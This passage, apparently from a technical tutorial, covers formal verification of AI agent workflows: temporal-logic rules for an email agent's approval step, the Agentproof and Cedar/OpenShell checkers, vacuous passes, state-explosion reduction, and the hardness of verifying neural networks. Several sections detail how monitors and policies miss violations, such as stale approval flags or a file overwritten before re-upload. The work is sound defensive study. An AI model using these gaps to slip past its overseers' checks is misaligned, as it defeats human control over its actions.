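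The "later" rule fails on both the faulty and the repaired agent because the run ends when the email goes out, so no approval can follow. The shortest counterexample is *write, approve, send*, which is what the agent should do. The rule is a liveness rule, so it has no monitor of the kind above, and the counterexample has to stay in the finished state forever.

Only "since the last write" separates the two agents. The faulty one fails it and the repaired one passes.

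### Agentproof: rules for workflow graphs

Agentproof, the tool by Xavier and colleagues, automatically builds both the model and the monitor for agents whose steps the developer has laid out as a graph. It supports four frameworks that describe workflows differently. LangGraph uses an explicit graph of nodes and edges, and CrewAI uses a list of tasks whose order depends on a setting. AutoGen uses an order of speakers in a group chat, and Google's ADK nests sequential, parallel and looping agents. Agentproof converts each workflow into a graph in which every node has a type, such as tool, language model, router or human.

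In LangGraph, it identifies a human step by the word "human" in the node's name. It would therefore classify an approval step called "manager_review" as a language-model step, and it might count a text-polishing step called "humanize_text" as human oversight. Apart from this problem, extraction was perfect on 27 test cases, but these used simplified stand-ins for real projects.

Agentproof then runs six structural checks, which need no temporal logic:

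- The start leads to every exit.
- Every reachable node can reach some exit.
- No node except an exit lacks an outgoing edge.
- Every edge out of a router is conditional.
- The graph contains a human step.
- Every tool node names its tools.

The human-step check is weak because the human step may be on a branch that never leads to a dangerous tool. An optional version requires a human step on every path to any listed tool.

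For rules about order, Agentproof has seven forms, which it compiles into monitor automata.

| Form | What breaks the rule | Monitor states |
|---|---|---|
| G !a | a occurs | 2 |
| a -> F b | a occurs again before b | 3 |
| a U b | before the first b, a step is neither a nor b | 3 |
| a -> F[<=k] b | b does not follow a within k steps | k + 2 |
| a -> F b -> F c | a occurs again before b and then c | 4 |
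| (A) AND (B) | either rule fails | states of A × states of B |
| (A) OR (B) | both rules fail | states of A × states of B |

Agentproof then runs a breadth-first search over pairs of graph node and monitor state to look for a violation, as in the email example. Because Agentproof treats every conditional branch as possible, the search misses no violation in the graph but can raise false alarms. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. For example, if a router lets only internal emails skip the review, the search still treats external emails as able to skip it.

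The graph also leaves out the tool layer's variables. In an agent built as a free loop, a language-model node leads to every tool, and every tool leads back to it. If the email agent were built this way, its graph would contain the spurious path *write, send*.

Xavier and colleagues planted typical defects in their 18 test workflows, so the results show what the tool can detect, but not how common the defects are. The workflow graphs have 5 to 12 nodes. Five workflows had a structural defect: two had dead ends, one could never reach its exit, one had a router with unconditional edges, and one had a tool node without tools. One of the dead ends was in an email agent that drafted replies to normal-priority messages but had no edge from that drafting step to the send step.

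The check found ten workflows with no human step. The researchers counted one as a false alarm because the task carried little risk, and reported a precision of 0.75. That figure implies that they counted only three findings as clearly correct and left out the other six as arguable.

The checks are fast enough at this scale. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes, and the search over pairs needed at most 24 pairs on the test workflows.

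### A sample rule that permits late approval

One of the 15 rules that Xavier and colleagues tested, "Deploy approval", applies to an agent that puts new software into use. The rule is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, and they base it on the change-management controls in SOC 2, an auditing standard. Such a control would normally require approval before deployment.

In the paper's definition, the monitor for this form starts idle. A deployment moves it to a waiting state, an approval returns it to idle, and another deployment while it is waiting breaks the rule. The rule is therefore broken only when two deployments occur with no approval between them. It permits approval after the fact, because the path *deploy, approve* takes the monitor from idle to waiting and back. It also permits deployment with no approval at all, because a run that ends after *deploy* leaves the monitor waiting, which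 is not a violation.

In standard LTL, a deployment violates this formula if no approval ever follows. This is a liveness rule, and a monitor reading a finite path can't detect such a violation, so Agentproof instead reports a violation only if a second deployment occurs before an approval. For the email agent, `send -> F approve` would therefore always pass, even if the send tool checked nothing, because the run ends after one send.

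This also affects the one case in which Agentproof's search found a violation that random traces had missed. The violation was a draft without the required review, but under the same definition, a path breaks that rule only if it drafts twice with no review in between. So either that workflow contains a loop, or the program is stricter than its description.

The correct rule is also hard to write in this language, which has no past operators and allows "not" only in the form that forbids an action outright. As a result, "no deployment until approval" does not fit the until form directly. The optional human-step check comes closer because it can require a human step on every path to the deployment tool, but it would still miss a change made after the approval. All 15 rules fit the seven forms, but Xavier and colleagues acknowledge a selection bias, because the same team wrote the rules and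 designed the language.

### Questions about a single request

Many commercial tools test a different kind of rule, usually called a policy, which applies to one tool call at a time. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a common choice for writing policies. According to *AutoCedar* (2026), a Cedar policy permits or forbids a principal (whoever is asking) to perform an action on a resource, optionally under conditions.

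Whether such rules ever permit a certain request is a question for a *solver*, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a runtime that controls what agents can access, includes a prover that uses the solver Z3. In the pull request that introduced it, zredlined (2026), a developer on the project, reports an end-to-end test in which it detected a way to leak data and a way around a write restriction. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, introduces the prover with a containment query, which asks whether one set of permissions stays within another. In formal terms, the solver looks for a request x such that

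new rules permit x, and the limit does not permit x.

If no such x exists, the new rules stay within the limit for every possible request, including those with web addresses and file names nobody thought to test. If one exists, the solver returns it as a single forbidden request that the rules would allow, without a path leading up to it. Google offers a similar Z3-based tool for rules written in its Common Expression Language. *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents the tool partly as a safeguard for rules that AI agents write.

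A solver can check whether the email agent may ever send to an address outside the company without any model of the agent's behaviour, because the question concerns a single request. Checking the order of actions requires such a model. For example, a one-request rule could permit sending only when the approved flag is true, and a solver could correctly prove that no send gets through without the flag. The faulty agent would still send text that was changed after approval, because its flag is out of date.

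*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that no rule about the command alone can handle. An agent uploads a harmless report, overwrites that file with a confidential inventory, and runs the same upload command again. Only the first upload should go through. The paper classes both Cedar and OpenShell as relying on stateless allowlists, which don't take earlier actions into account.

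Vendors are starting to support rules that refer to earlier events in a session. AWS has built Dogwood, a language based on Cedar, for such rules (AWS's *Temporal policies*). According to InfoQ (2026), rule sets that use these temporal conditions lose Cedar's automated analysis, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Raman (2026) explains in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell partly because it makes comparing rule sets decidable and partly as a path to temporal rules. These two aims may conflict if OpenShell adds temporal rules the way Dogwood does. Rules about order can still be analyzed, since a checker can handle the three-state monitor easily, but the analysis needs a model of what the agent can do between requests.

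### Rules written by a language model

Most developers are not used to writing formulas, so they may want a language model to translate the requirements. AWS already sells a service, announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), that converts plain-language rules into Cedar. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) also translates agent instructions into rules for single requests, and leaves rules about the order of actions to future work.

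Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tested GPT-5 on translating plain-English plans from PlanBench, a set of planning problems. GPT-5 turned each plan into an LTL formula and a model for the checker NuSMV. The formula had the form F(goal), meaning that the plan eventually reaches its goal. NuSMV then determined whether the plan was valid.

GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 96.3 percent. F1 combines precision and recall. Precision, the share of plans judged valid that were valid, was 99.4 percent, and recall, the share of valid plans judged valid, was 93.3 percent. Most errors were therefore rejections of valid plans, which is safer than accepting invalid ones. These figures exclude the 6.9 percent of cases in which the translation could not be parsed. If those count as failures, the share of correct verdicts falls from 95.9 to about 89 percent.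 When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, without a formal model, it scored an F1 of 99.65 percent in about a third of the time.

The translation step therefore made the verdicts less accurate on this task. But it lets a person inspect the model and the formula, and the checker's reasoning from them is exact. F1 measures only the verdicts. In several cases, GPT-5 wrote models that passed verification but did not fully capture the plan's intent, and Ramani and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. A newer language model may well make fewer such errors, but a correct verdict would still not show that the formula is right.

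Safety rules for agents are also harder to translate than F(goal). The translator has to choose between "earlier", "later" and "since the last write", and the sentence being translated often doesn't specify which. All three formulas for the email agent are valid LTL, so a syntax check can't catch the wrong ones. The engineer can catch them by checking each candidate formula against a few paths that the rule should allow or reject, as in the table of three paths above. It helps if whoever picks these paths has not seen the formula.

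### Rules that pass because nothing happens

A rule of the form "if a, then b" is true whenever a never happens. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the example of the rule that every request is eventually acknowledged, which passes *vacuously* on any system that never makes a request. In an agent, a misspelt tool name can cause a vacuous pass. If the rule mentions "send_mail" but the tool's real name is "send_email", the monitor never detects a send and the rule passes.

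A simple precaution is to compare the names in the rules with a list of the names that exist. Cedar's validator does this by checking every action and attribute in a rule against a declared vocabulary. The comparison misses a send tool that exists but is unreachable because of a mistake in the model. Xavier and colleagues would have set aside a rule about such a tool in their evaluation, because they counted a rule as applicable to a workflow only if the rule's events appeared in the workflow's traces. However, a small number of random traces can also miss a reachable tool.

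The general test for a vacuous pass is to replace part of the formula and run the checker again. *Robust Vacuity* defines a pass as vacuous if the formula has a part that any other formula could replace without changing the result. In the email rule, the part to test is "¬write S approve". The strictest replacement is *false*, which turns the rule into G(send → false), or "nothing is ever sent". If the model satisfies this stricter rule, the approval condition did not affect the original result. If the checker instead returns *write, approve, send*, the model that passed the original rule does send emails. The same witness showed earlier that the repaired agent can still do its job.

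These tests take a modest amount of time for most rules. According to a theorem listed in *LASA* (2025), a work on checking the security of computer chips, the time is at most proportional to the time for one ordinary check multiplied by the length of the formula. It can rise sharply when the same part occurs several times in a formula. Commercial model checkers run such tests as a standard step, but *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that agent harnesses have no equivalent for hand-written checks such as a test suite that must pass before the agent may finish.

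The replacement test catches one of the two bad wordings for the email agent. Replacing *approve* with *false* in Agentproof's `send -> F approve` leaves a rule against sending twice. The agent sends only once, so the rule still passes, and the approval evidently made no difference. The test misses the mistake in G(send → O approve). That rule passes because an approval comes before each email the faulty agent sends, but replacing its approval condition with *false* makes it fail because the agent does send emails. To find the mistake, the engineer has to try the rule on a path such as *write, approve, write, send* and notice that it passes.

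## Running the search and containing the state explosion

The model of the email agent has six reachable states because it handles a single email. A real assistant may have several emails in progress, each at its own stage. If the emails are independent, every combination of stages can occur, so two emails have 6 × 6 = 36 states and n emails have 6ⁿ. Ten emails have about 60 million states, and twenty have about 3.7 quadrillion.

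In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) note that n processes with m states each may have mⁿ states together. Data has the same effect, since a counter with n bits has 2ⁿ states. No algorithm can avoid this growth in every case unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

TLC searched the largest model in *TraceFix*, which has 7.7 million states, in 45 seconds. At that speed, a complete search would take about six minutes for ten emails and nearly 700 years for twenty.

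Finding the flaw takes far less work than proving there is none. The faulty agent can break the rule in four steps, however many emails it handles. With ten emails, only 1,101 of the 60 million states lie within four steps of the start, and a breadth-first search finds the violation among them.

If the emails share nothing, the engineer doesn't need the large model. Keeping only one email's actions from any twenty-email path gives a path of the one-email model, so checking that model's six states is enough to check the rule for all twenty. The larger model matters when the emails share something, such as a tool layer that stores one approval without recording which draft it belongs to. The number of states then differs from 6ⁿ, but it still grows quickly with each email.

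### Symmetry: counting the emails in each state

If the tool layer treats all emails alike, it doesn't matter which email has a draft and which has an approval. *Symmetry reduction* merges states that differ only in this way. For the email agent, the model only needs to record how many emails are in each of the six states. The number of ways to distribute n emails over six states is the binomial coefficient C(n + 5, 5).

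| Emails | States with named emails | States with counts only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 36 | 21 |
| 10 | 60,466,176 | 3,003 |
| 20 | about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 53,130 |

In the smaller model, an action lowers one count and raises another. *Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* (2012) calls this a change in representation and not yet an abstraction, because the counts omit only the names. A search that finds no violation is therefore still a proof. If the search finds one, the tester can assign the names freely because the emails are interchangeable.

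Both the tool layer and the rule have to treat the emails alike. If ten of the twenty emails go to customers and need a second approval, only emails within the same group are interchangeable. Even with only six states per email in both groups, there would be 3,003 × 3,003 combinations, about 9 million.

Sometimes a rule concerns one particular email. *Chiefly Symmetric* (2012) handles the equivalent case for operating-system processes that compete for a lock by tracking one process exactly and counting how many of the others are in each state. For twenty emails, this method gives 6 × 42,504 = 255,024 states, and the result for the chosen email holds for each of the others.

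*Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* also abstracts the counts, so that one finite model can cover any number of processes. For the email agent, an engineer could replace each count with "none", "one" or "several", which leaves at most 3⁶ = 729 states for any number of emails. But when one of "several" emails moves on, the model has to allow for either one or several remaining, which can produce spurious counterexamples.

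### Partial-order reduction: skipping equivalent orders

Writing email A and then email B leads to the same state as writing B and then A. If ten emails each need a first draft, the agent can write them in 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 1,024 different states. All the orders end in the same state, and *partial-order reduction* explores only one of them, which passes through 11 states.

The checker takes as input the ordinary model and information about which actions are independent. It may skip one order of two actions only if neither action can block the other, both orders lead to the same state, and the skipped states don't matter to the rule. It also must not postpone an action forever by looping through other actions. Under these conditions, a search that finishes without finding a violation still proves that the rule holds.

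The risk is that the engineer or the tool overlooks a dependence between actions. Suppose all emails share one approval flag, and any write clears it. Approving email A and then writing email B leaves the flag cleared, but the reverse order leaves it set. If the checker treated these actions as independent, it could discard the order that breaks the rule. Clarke and colleagues describe the reduction as one of the most successful techniques for software whose parts run without a common clock. The SPIN checker relies on it.

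### Decision diagrams: searching sets of states

*Symbolic search* handles whole sets of states at once instead of listing their members. A formula can describe such a set. The six reachable states of the faulty email agent, for example, are exactly those that satisfy

(approved → draft) ∧ (changed → approved) ∧ (sent → approved).

A *binary decision diagram* stores the formula as a chart of yes-or-no questions about the variables, in a fixed order, and stores identical parts only once. The chart for this formula needs five questions. For a second email, the same five questions can follow wherever the first chart ends in "yes". Twenty emails therefore need 100 questions to describe all 3.7 quadrillion states. The sets of states partway through the search need more questions, but at most tens of thousands.

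The checker takes two formulas as input, one for the initial states and one for the permitted steps. It starts with the set of initial states, computes all their successors in one operation and adds them to the set. It repeats this until no new states appear. The set then contains every reachable state, so this method can also prove that no bad state is reachable. If the set does contain a bad state, the checker works back through the earlier sets to find a path from an initial state to it.

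This loses no behaviour, but the memory needed is hard to predict. If all the questions about drafts came first in the chart for twenty emails, it would need a separate path for every combination of answers, and so more than a million questions. Clarke and colleagues note that a good order is hard to find and that some formulas have none. One example is the formula for the middle bit of the product of two numbers. But on suitable circuits and protocols, the method handled more than 10²⁰ states, and later versions handled more than 10¹²⁰.

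Decision diagrams were long difficult to combine with symmetry reduction because the diagram linking each state to its equivalents became too large. Appold (2010), in *Efficient Symmetry Reduction and the Use of State Symmetries*, avoids building that diagram by choosing a representative for each group of equivalent states during the search.

### Bounded search: looking for a path of limited length

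*Bounded model checking* asks whether a violation exists within k steps. The tool makes one copy of the variables for each moment, s₀ to sₖ, and joins them in a single formula:

I(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ)).

In the formula, I describes the initial states, R the permitted steps and B the bad states. R also lets a finished run stay in the same state, so that the formula covers paths that end early. A *SAT solver*, which handles formulas whose variables are all true or false, then searches for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, because its values give the state at each moment.

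For the faulty email agent, the formula has no solution for k = 3 but has one for k = 4, which corresponds to *write, approve, write, send*. With twenty emails, each copy has 80 variables, so the five copies need only 400, plus some to encode the actions. Solvers can handle far larger formulas. Clarke and colleagues cite a case in which a solver took 69 seconds to find the shortest violation, 37 steps long, in a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory cells.

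However, "no solution" covers only paths of up to k steps. In one *TraceFix* model, TLC found a deadlock at the end of a 97-step path. A search limited to 50 steps would almost certainly have missed it.

A bounded search becomes a proof if k is at least the *diameter*, the greatest number of steps in any shortest path between two states. For the single email, four steps are enough, because no reachable state is farther from the start. For twenty independent emails, the farthest state is 80 steps away. In larger models, the diameter is usually hard to compute.

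Induction, which the PocketFlow proof used, can also turn bounded checks into a proof, with each check covering at most one step. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents that write proofs about TLA+ models access to both kinds of checker. TLC enumerates the states of finite models, and Apalache uses a solver to run bounded searches and test whether a condition is inductive. The final proof must also pass a separate proof checker.

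*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) uses language-model agents to plan bounded checks for software too large for one search. The system found confirmed defects in heavily tested libraries, but when it finds none, that result holds only within the bounds checked.

### Abstraction refinement: adding detail after a false alarm

An abstraction that keeps every real step can prove a rule, but it may also produce spurious counterexamples. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* uses these false alarms to decide which details the model needs. It works as a loop:

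1. Check the abstract model. If the rule holds there, it also holds in the detailed model, and the loop ends.
2. If the checker returns a counterexample, replay it on the detailed model. If every step works, the violation is real, and the loop ends.
3. If a step fails, add the detail that explains the failure and return to step 1.

In the repaired email agent, a write after approval sets `changed` to true and then clears the approval. The rule uses only `changed` and `sent`, so the first abstraction keeps just these two variables. Because it hides `approved`, it must allow both values. A write may therefore set `changed` to true and a send may go through, so the checker returns the path *write, send*.

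This path fails at its first step in the detailed model, where the first write leaves `changed` false because there is no approval yet. The engineer or the tool therefore adds the missing variable, `approved`, to the abstraction. None of the new abstraction's four reachable states is bad, so the rule holds, even though the abstraction still ignores `draft` and lets a person approve an email before any text exists.

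The faulty agent needs one more round.

| Variables in the abstraction | Faulty agent | Repaired agent |
|---|---|---|
| changed, sent | *write, send*: spurious | *write, send*: spurious |
| approved, changed, sent | *approve, write, send*: spurious | No violation: rule proved |
| draft, approved, changed, sent | *write, approve, write, send*: real | Not needed |

This saves little in such a small model, but the saving would be enormous if `draft` held the full text of an email instead of one bit. On a finite model, the loop always ends because each round splits some merged states, but in the worst case it splits them all and restores the whole model. If the data is unlimited, the loop may never end. Many software model checkers use this loop, including those from Microsoft's SLAM project.

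All these methods can report real violations, but they differ in what a search without a violation establishes about the model.

| Method | Result if it finds no violation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry reduction | Proof | The merged parts are not really interchangeable |
| Partial-order reduction | Proof | The tool treats dependent actions as independent |
| Decision diagrams | Proof | The diagram outgrows the memory |
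| Bounded search | No violation within k steps | The violation lies deeper |
| Abstraction refinement | Proof | The loop restores too much detail to finish |

### State counts for groups of agents

*TraceFix* shows how quickly models grow when several agents work at the same time. In its simplest tasks, the agents exchange no messages and share only locks, which let one agent at a time use a resource. In two of the three families of these tasks, TLC found 525 states with three agents, 33,000 with five and 2.1 million with seven. These numbers are close to 8³, 8⁵ and 8⁷, so each added agent, together with its lock, multiplies the count by about eight.

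Messages make the number of states harder to predict. Among the tasks with seven agents, it ranges from 12,000 to 7.7 million. The model with the fewest states has 20 message channels and the one with the most has 17, so more channels do not always mean more states. One likely reason is that an agent waiting for a message can't act, which rules out many orders of events.

The paper reports that checking finished within 60 seconds for all 48 final models, with a median below one second. It concludes that the time does not track the number of states. That is true of the small models, but the three that took longer than 30 seconds all had at least 2.1 million states, and a search that visits every state must eventually take longer as the number of states grows.

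The 60-second figure also describes the models after repair. Five of the 29 failed attempts before that were searches that ran out of time. The fix was to lower the limit on queue length or simplify how agents retry failed work. In a later test of the five hard tasks with the most channels, one did not finish within 300 seconds even at the default limit of three messages per channel, so its 60-second result presumably comes from a lower limit or a simpler version.

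Whether the queue limit excludes any paths depends on how the model applies it. *TraceFix* treats a fourth message in a channel as a violation, so a model that passes has no path with one, and the limit has excluded nothing. Lowering the limit for such a model either leaves the search the same size or produces a violation that forces a change to the protocol. The search would shrink only if the limit also stopped agents from sending to a full queue, and the model would then lack the paths where queues exceed the limit.

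Other limits do exclude behaviour. The number of agents is fixed, so a result for seven may not hold for eight. Counters have a maximum. Simplified retries are the most serious case, because the researchers simplified them only in the model and kept the full retries in the simulated tasks that the agents later performed. Of the 20 deadlocks that TLC found, six occurred because a coordinating agent stopped while others were still retrying. A model with simpler retries may leave out the paths on which such faults occur. *TraceFix* calls this semantic drift and acknowledges that it narrows what the proof covers.

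*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds mainly to find violations. It models five protocols that agents use to communicate with tools or with each other, including the widely used Model Context Protocol (MCP). The MCP model has three sessions, three tools and eight messages, and no run exceeds twelve operations. TLC checks each rule separately, because otherwise it would stop at the first violation and leave the other rules untested. It found each violation in less than five minutes.

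Zheng and colleagues also combined protocols in pairs, but not in threes, because a third protocol would multiply the states and make it harder to see which connection caused a failure. In the eight combined models, 30 of 43 security rules failed. They argue that more sessions or tools would only add symmetric variants of the same failures. This is a good reason to expect the 30 violations in a larger system too, since it can usually still follow the same path. But the 13 rules that passed could fail after a thirteenth operation or with a fourth tool.

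### When a search does not finish

The engineer should first find out what makes the model grow. Running it with one, two and three emails shows how much each email adds. If the model is already too large with one email, the cause is probably data or memory.

Keeping a log in the model is a common cause of state explosion. If the model of the faulty agent records every action, two paths that used to meet in the same state now have different logs, so the search can no longer merge them. With logs of up to ten actions, the six states become 1,526, and each further action roughly doubles the number. The monitor automaton for the email rule replaces the log with one true-or-false value and a bad state.

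Stored data can be worse. If the tool layer keeps a 32-bit checksum of the approved text, that variable alone has about 4.3 billion possible values. The rule only depends on whether the checksum matches the current text, and one bit can record that. (If two texts can share a checksum, the model has to allow for a false match.)

The order of the cuts matters, because the early ones keep the result a proof:

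1. **Remove unused detail.** Drop logs, times and text that neither the rule nor the tool layer's checks use. Check each rule in its own run, with only the variables it needs.
2. **Merge equivalent cases.** Apply symmetry and partial-order reduction, or switch to decision diagrams.
3. **Allow extra behaviour.** Merge more states but keep all their steps, and replay any counterexample on the detailed model.
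4. **Limit the size.** Reduce the number of emails, the length of queues or the depth of the search. This can remove real violations, so it comes last.

If every path of the larger model still has a counterpart in the smaller one, a cut can cause false alarms but can't hide a violation. If the cut leaves some paths without a counterpart, the engineer can test it by putting a known flaw into the model and checking whether the search still finds it. For example, if the model is limited to one email, the search can't find the flaw in which two drafts share a single approval, so that limit is too low. Passing this test shows only that the cut preserves the planted flaw, since other flaws may need three emails or a longer queue to appear.

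If the search still doesn't finish, the partial result is worth reporting if its limits are clear. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) describes a protocol that lets agents attach checkable records to their claims. TLC explored every reachable state of three small models of the protocol, 38,563 states in total, and found no violation. In a larger model, with three claims, two agents and two verifiers, it reached more than 166 million states without finding a violation before the computing resources ran out.

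The three completed searches can still miss faults. All three use symmetry, which loses nothing if the agents and claims are interchangeable. But they also do not search states with more than six audit log entries, so they would miss a violation that needs a seventh. Checking the limit as a rule, as *TraceFix* does, would have reported an error when the log exceeded it. Splitting the protocol into three models can also miss a fault that needs features from more than one of them.

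For the unfinished search, the depth reached is more informative than the number of states. If a breadth-first search has examined every state within nine steps of the start and found no violation, it has proved that none occurs within nine steps. A reader can't tell from a count of 166 million states how deep the search went. The repaired email agent from the refinement example has five reachable states per email, so a useful report might read: "TLC examined all 125 states for three emails and found no violation. With twenty emails, it completed the first nine steps without a violation and then ran out of memory." The report should also name the rule, the tools in the model and every limit that could have removed a path.

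*Token Coherence* (2026) is an example of such caution. Its model covers three agents that share one document and has about 2,400 states. The author expects the rules to hold for ten agents because the model is symmetric, but adds, "I have not verified it and will not claim it."

Most small agents won't need these measures. If an agent works on one task, makes one tool call at a time and relies on a few flags, its tool layer has perhaps tens to thousands of states, which a checker can search in seconds. Models become hard to search when several tasks or agents run at once, when variables hold raw data instead of one of a few classes, or when the state includes the system's history.

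## Why a neural network does not fit inside the model

The models in the previous sections let the checker try every call, so it can return paths that the network in use would never produce. If a model included the network, the checker would return only paths that the network can produce. Such a model exists in principle but is far too large to search.

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once, so the number of possible input texts is finite. For each text, it computes a score for every possible next token, stored with a fixed number of digits. The network and its text therefore form a finite-state system, in which the state is the text so far and each step adds a token. The software often picks the token partly at random, which a checker can treat as a nondeterministic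 choice. In theory, the breadth-first search used on the email agent would work here too and eventually finish.

In practice, there are far too many possible texts to check one by one. It is also hard to prove what the network does in even a single step for a whole set of texts.

### The state is the whole text

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the agent has read 1,000 tokens of text, about as many as in a short email thread. There are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible histories of that length, and each further token multiplies the number by 100,000. The largest state spaces that decision diagrams have handled contain a little over 10¹²⁰ states.

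Most of these histories are gibberish, but even with only ten plausible tokens at each position, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would remain. An engineer can also fix the starting text and limit how far the search goes. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies bounded probabilistic checking to text generated by a language model. But even a search that follows only the ten most likely tokens at each step reaches 10²⁰ texts after 20 tokens, and 20 tokens are barely enough for one short tool call.

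The models of the tool layer stay small because they can leave out most of the past. But a network's next output can depend on any word in its context, including an instruction from hundreds of tokens earlier. A model can represent two histories as the same state only if someone has shown that the network behaves the same way after both.

A decision diagram can describe a huge set of states compactly, so a large number of states doesn't by itself rule out a search. The set of all 1,000-token texts, for example, is easy to describe. Describing the texts after which the network requests a send is harder, because the only exact description available is the network itself, with all its weights.

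*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tries to avoid the growth with text length by computing guarantees that hold for contexts of any length. Its experiments use models with two layers of width 64, none of them pretrained. The methods it tried gave no guarantee that holds at every length for one important class, models with gates that control how the memory changes. It is an open question whether a better method of fixed size exists.

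### One step for many inputs

Running a network on one input is easy, but a proof has to cover a whole set of inputs. The difference already appears in a network with two units, which Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, use as an example:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂).

ReLU, a common function in neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so each unit is either on or off.

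Suppose the rule is that the output must be at least 2.4 whenever x₁ is between 0.7 and 0.8 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.5. Testing can't cover all these inputs, but a verifier can calculate with the ranges. The sum x₁ + 4x₂ lies between 2.3 and 2.8, so the second unit is always on. The sum 2x₁ − 3x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.4, so the first unit may be on or off. All the verifier knows about this unit is that it contributes at least zero. That gives an output of at least 2.3, which is too low to prove the rule. The verifier therefore has to consider two cases:

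- **First unit on:** The output is 3x₁ + x₂, which is at least 2.5.
- **First unit off:** The output is x₁ + 4x₂. The unit is off only if 3x₂ ≥ 2x₁, so x₂ is at least 0.467 and the output at least 2.56.

The rule holds in both cases. Within each case the network is a linear formula, and a computer can find its minimum quickly. But each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 undecided units give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

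Solvers avoid most of these cases by narrowing the ranges first. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a unit whose input the solver has shown to be at least 3. The unit must be on, so the solver doesn't need to split it into two cases. The work therefore depends less on the size of the network than on how many units the input set leaves undecided. That number may range from a few units for a small set around one input to almost all of them for a large and varied set.

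Language models are harder to check. GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, has 36,864 comparable units for each token it reads. An agent also runs the network once for each token it produces, so a 50-token tool call takes 50 runs, and each run reads the tokens that the earlier runs produced.

A proof also has to allow for rounding. Sena and colleagues' network gives 2.745 for the input (0.749, 0.498), which satisfies a rule that the output must be at least 2.7. If the software keeps only six binary digits after the point, the result is about 2.69 and breaks the rule. A property proved for exact numbers can therefore fail in the program that runs. This matters for language models because many operators store the weights with few bits to save memory, a practice called *quantization*.

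### What the hardness results say

Several theorems show that no method can quickly determine, for every network, whether some permitted input produces a forbidden output.

For ReLU networks with linear conditions on the inputs and outputs, as in the example above, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. For quantized networks, Amir and colleagues cite a proof that verification is PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe is harder than NP-complete. That proof allows rules about the individual bits of the numbers, so it doesn't show that rounding makes every simple rule harder to check.

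In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Their encoders take a text as input and return a number, and the problem is to decide whether any text makes a given encoder return 1. Verifying a richer rule would be at least as hard, because a verifier would have to solve this problem too.

| Network | Inputs | Result |
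|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Real numbers within linear limits | NP-complete |
| Quantized network | Numbers with few bits | PSPACE-hard |
| Transformer encoder | Text of any length | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | Text of at most n tokens, n in unary | NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder | Text of at most n tokens, n in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Transformer encoder, fixed-width arithmetic | Text of any length | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

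*Undecidable* means that no program can answer the question correctly for every encoder. The proof relies on encoders that can number the positions in a text without limit and direct all their attention to the highest-scoring tokens. The result still holds if the number of digits in the encoder's arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

The two rows with a length limit differ only in how the limit is written. In unary, a limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 marks, so the problem description is as long as the text. In binary, it takes ten digits, and each further digit doubles the permitted length. Running time is measured against the length of the description, so the same running time looks much worse when the limit is written in binary.

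With fixed-width arithmetic, the numbers that mark positions must eventually repeat, which makes the question decidable. It is still NEXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and this conclusion does not rely on an unproved conjecture. The hardness proof allows arbitrary ways of marking positions. For the periodic ones common in practice, Sälzer and colleagues prove only an upper limit, that the problem is in NEXPTIME.

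The problem is decidable for a language model with a fixed context window and fixed-width arithmetic, because such a model has finitely many states. Most language models in agents are decoders, a related design that these theorems do not directly cover.

Only experiments can show how well the tools work on trained networks. A hardness theorem means that every method that always gives the right answer is slow on some networks, but those may be networks that nobody would train. Deciding whether a true-or-false formula has a solution is also NP-complete, yet solvers find violations in circuits with thousands of memory cells. Sälzer and colleagues also point out that undecidability does not rule out incomplete methods, which may fail to reach an answer.

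### What verifiers can solve today

The best recent evidence comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 tools. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The tool must prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or return an input that violates it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing.

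The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It calculates ranges and splits cases, as in the example above, using a graphics processor. Its results on seven of the benchmarks show which networks are hard.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input numbers | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
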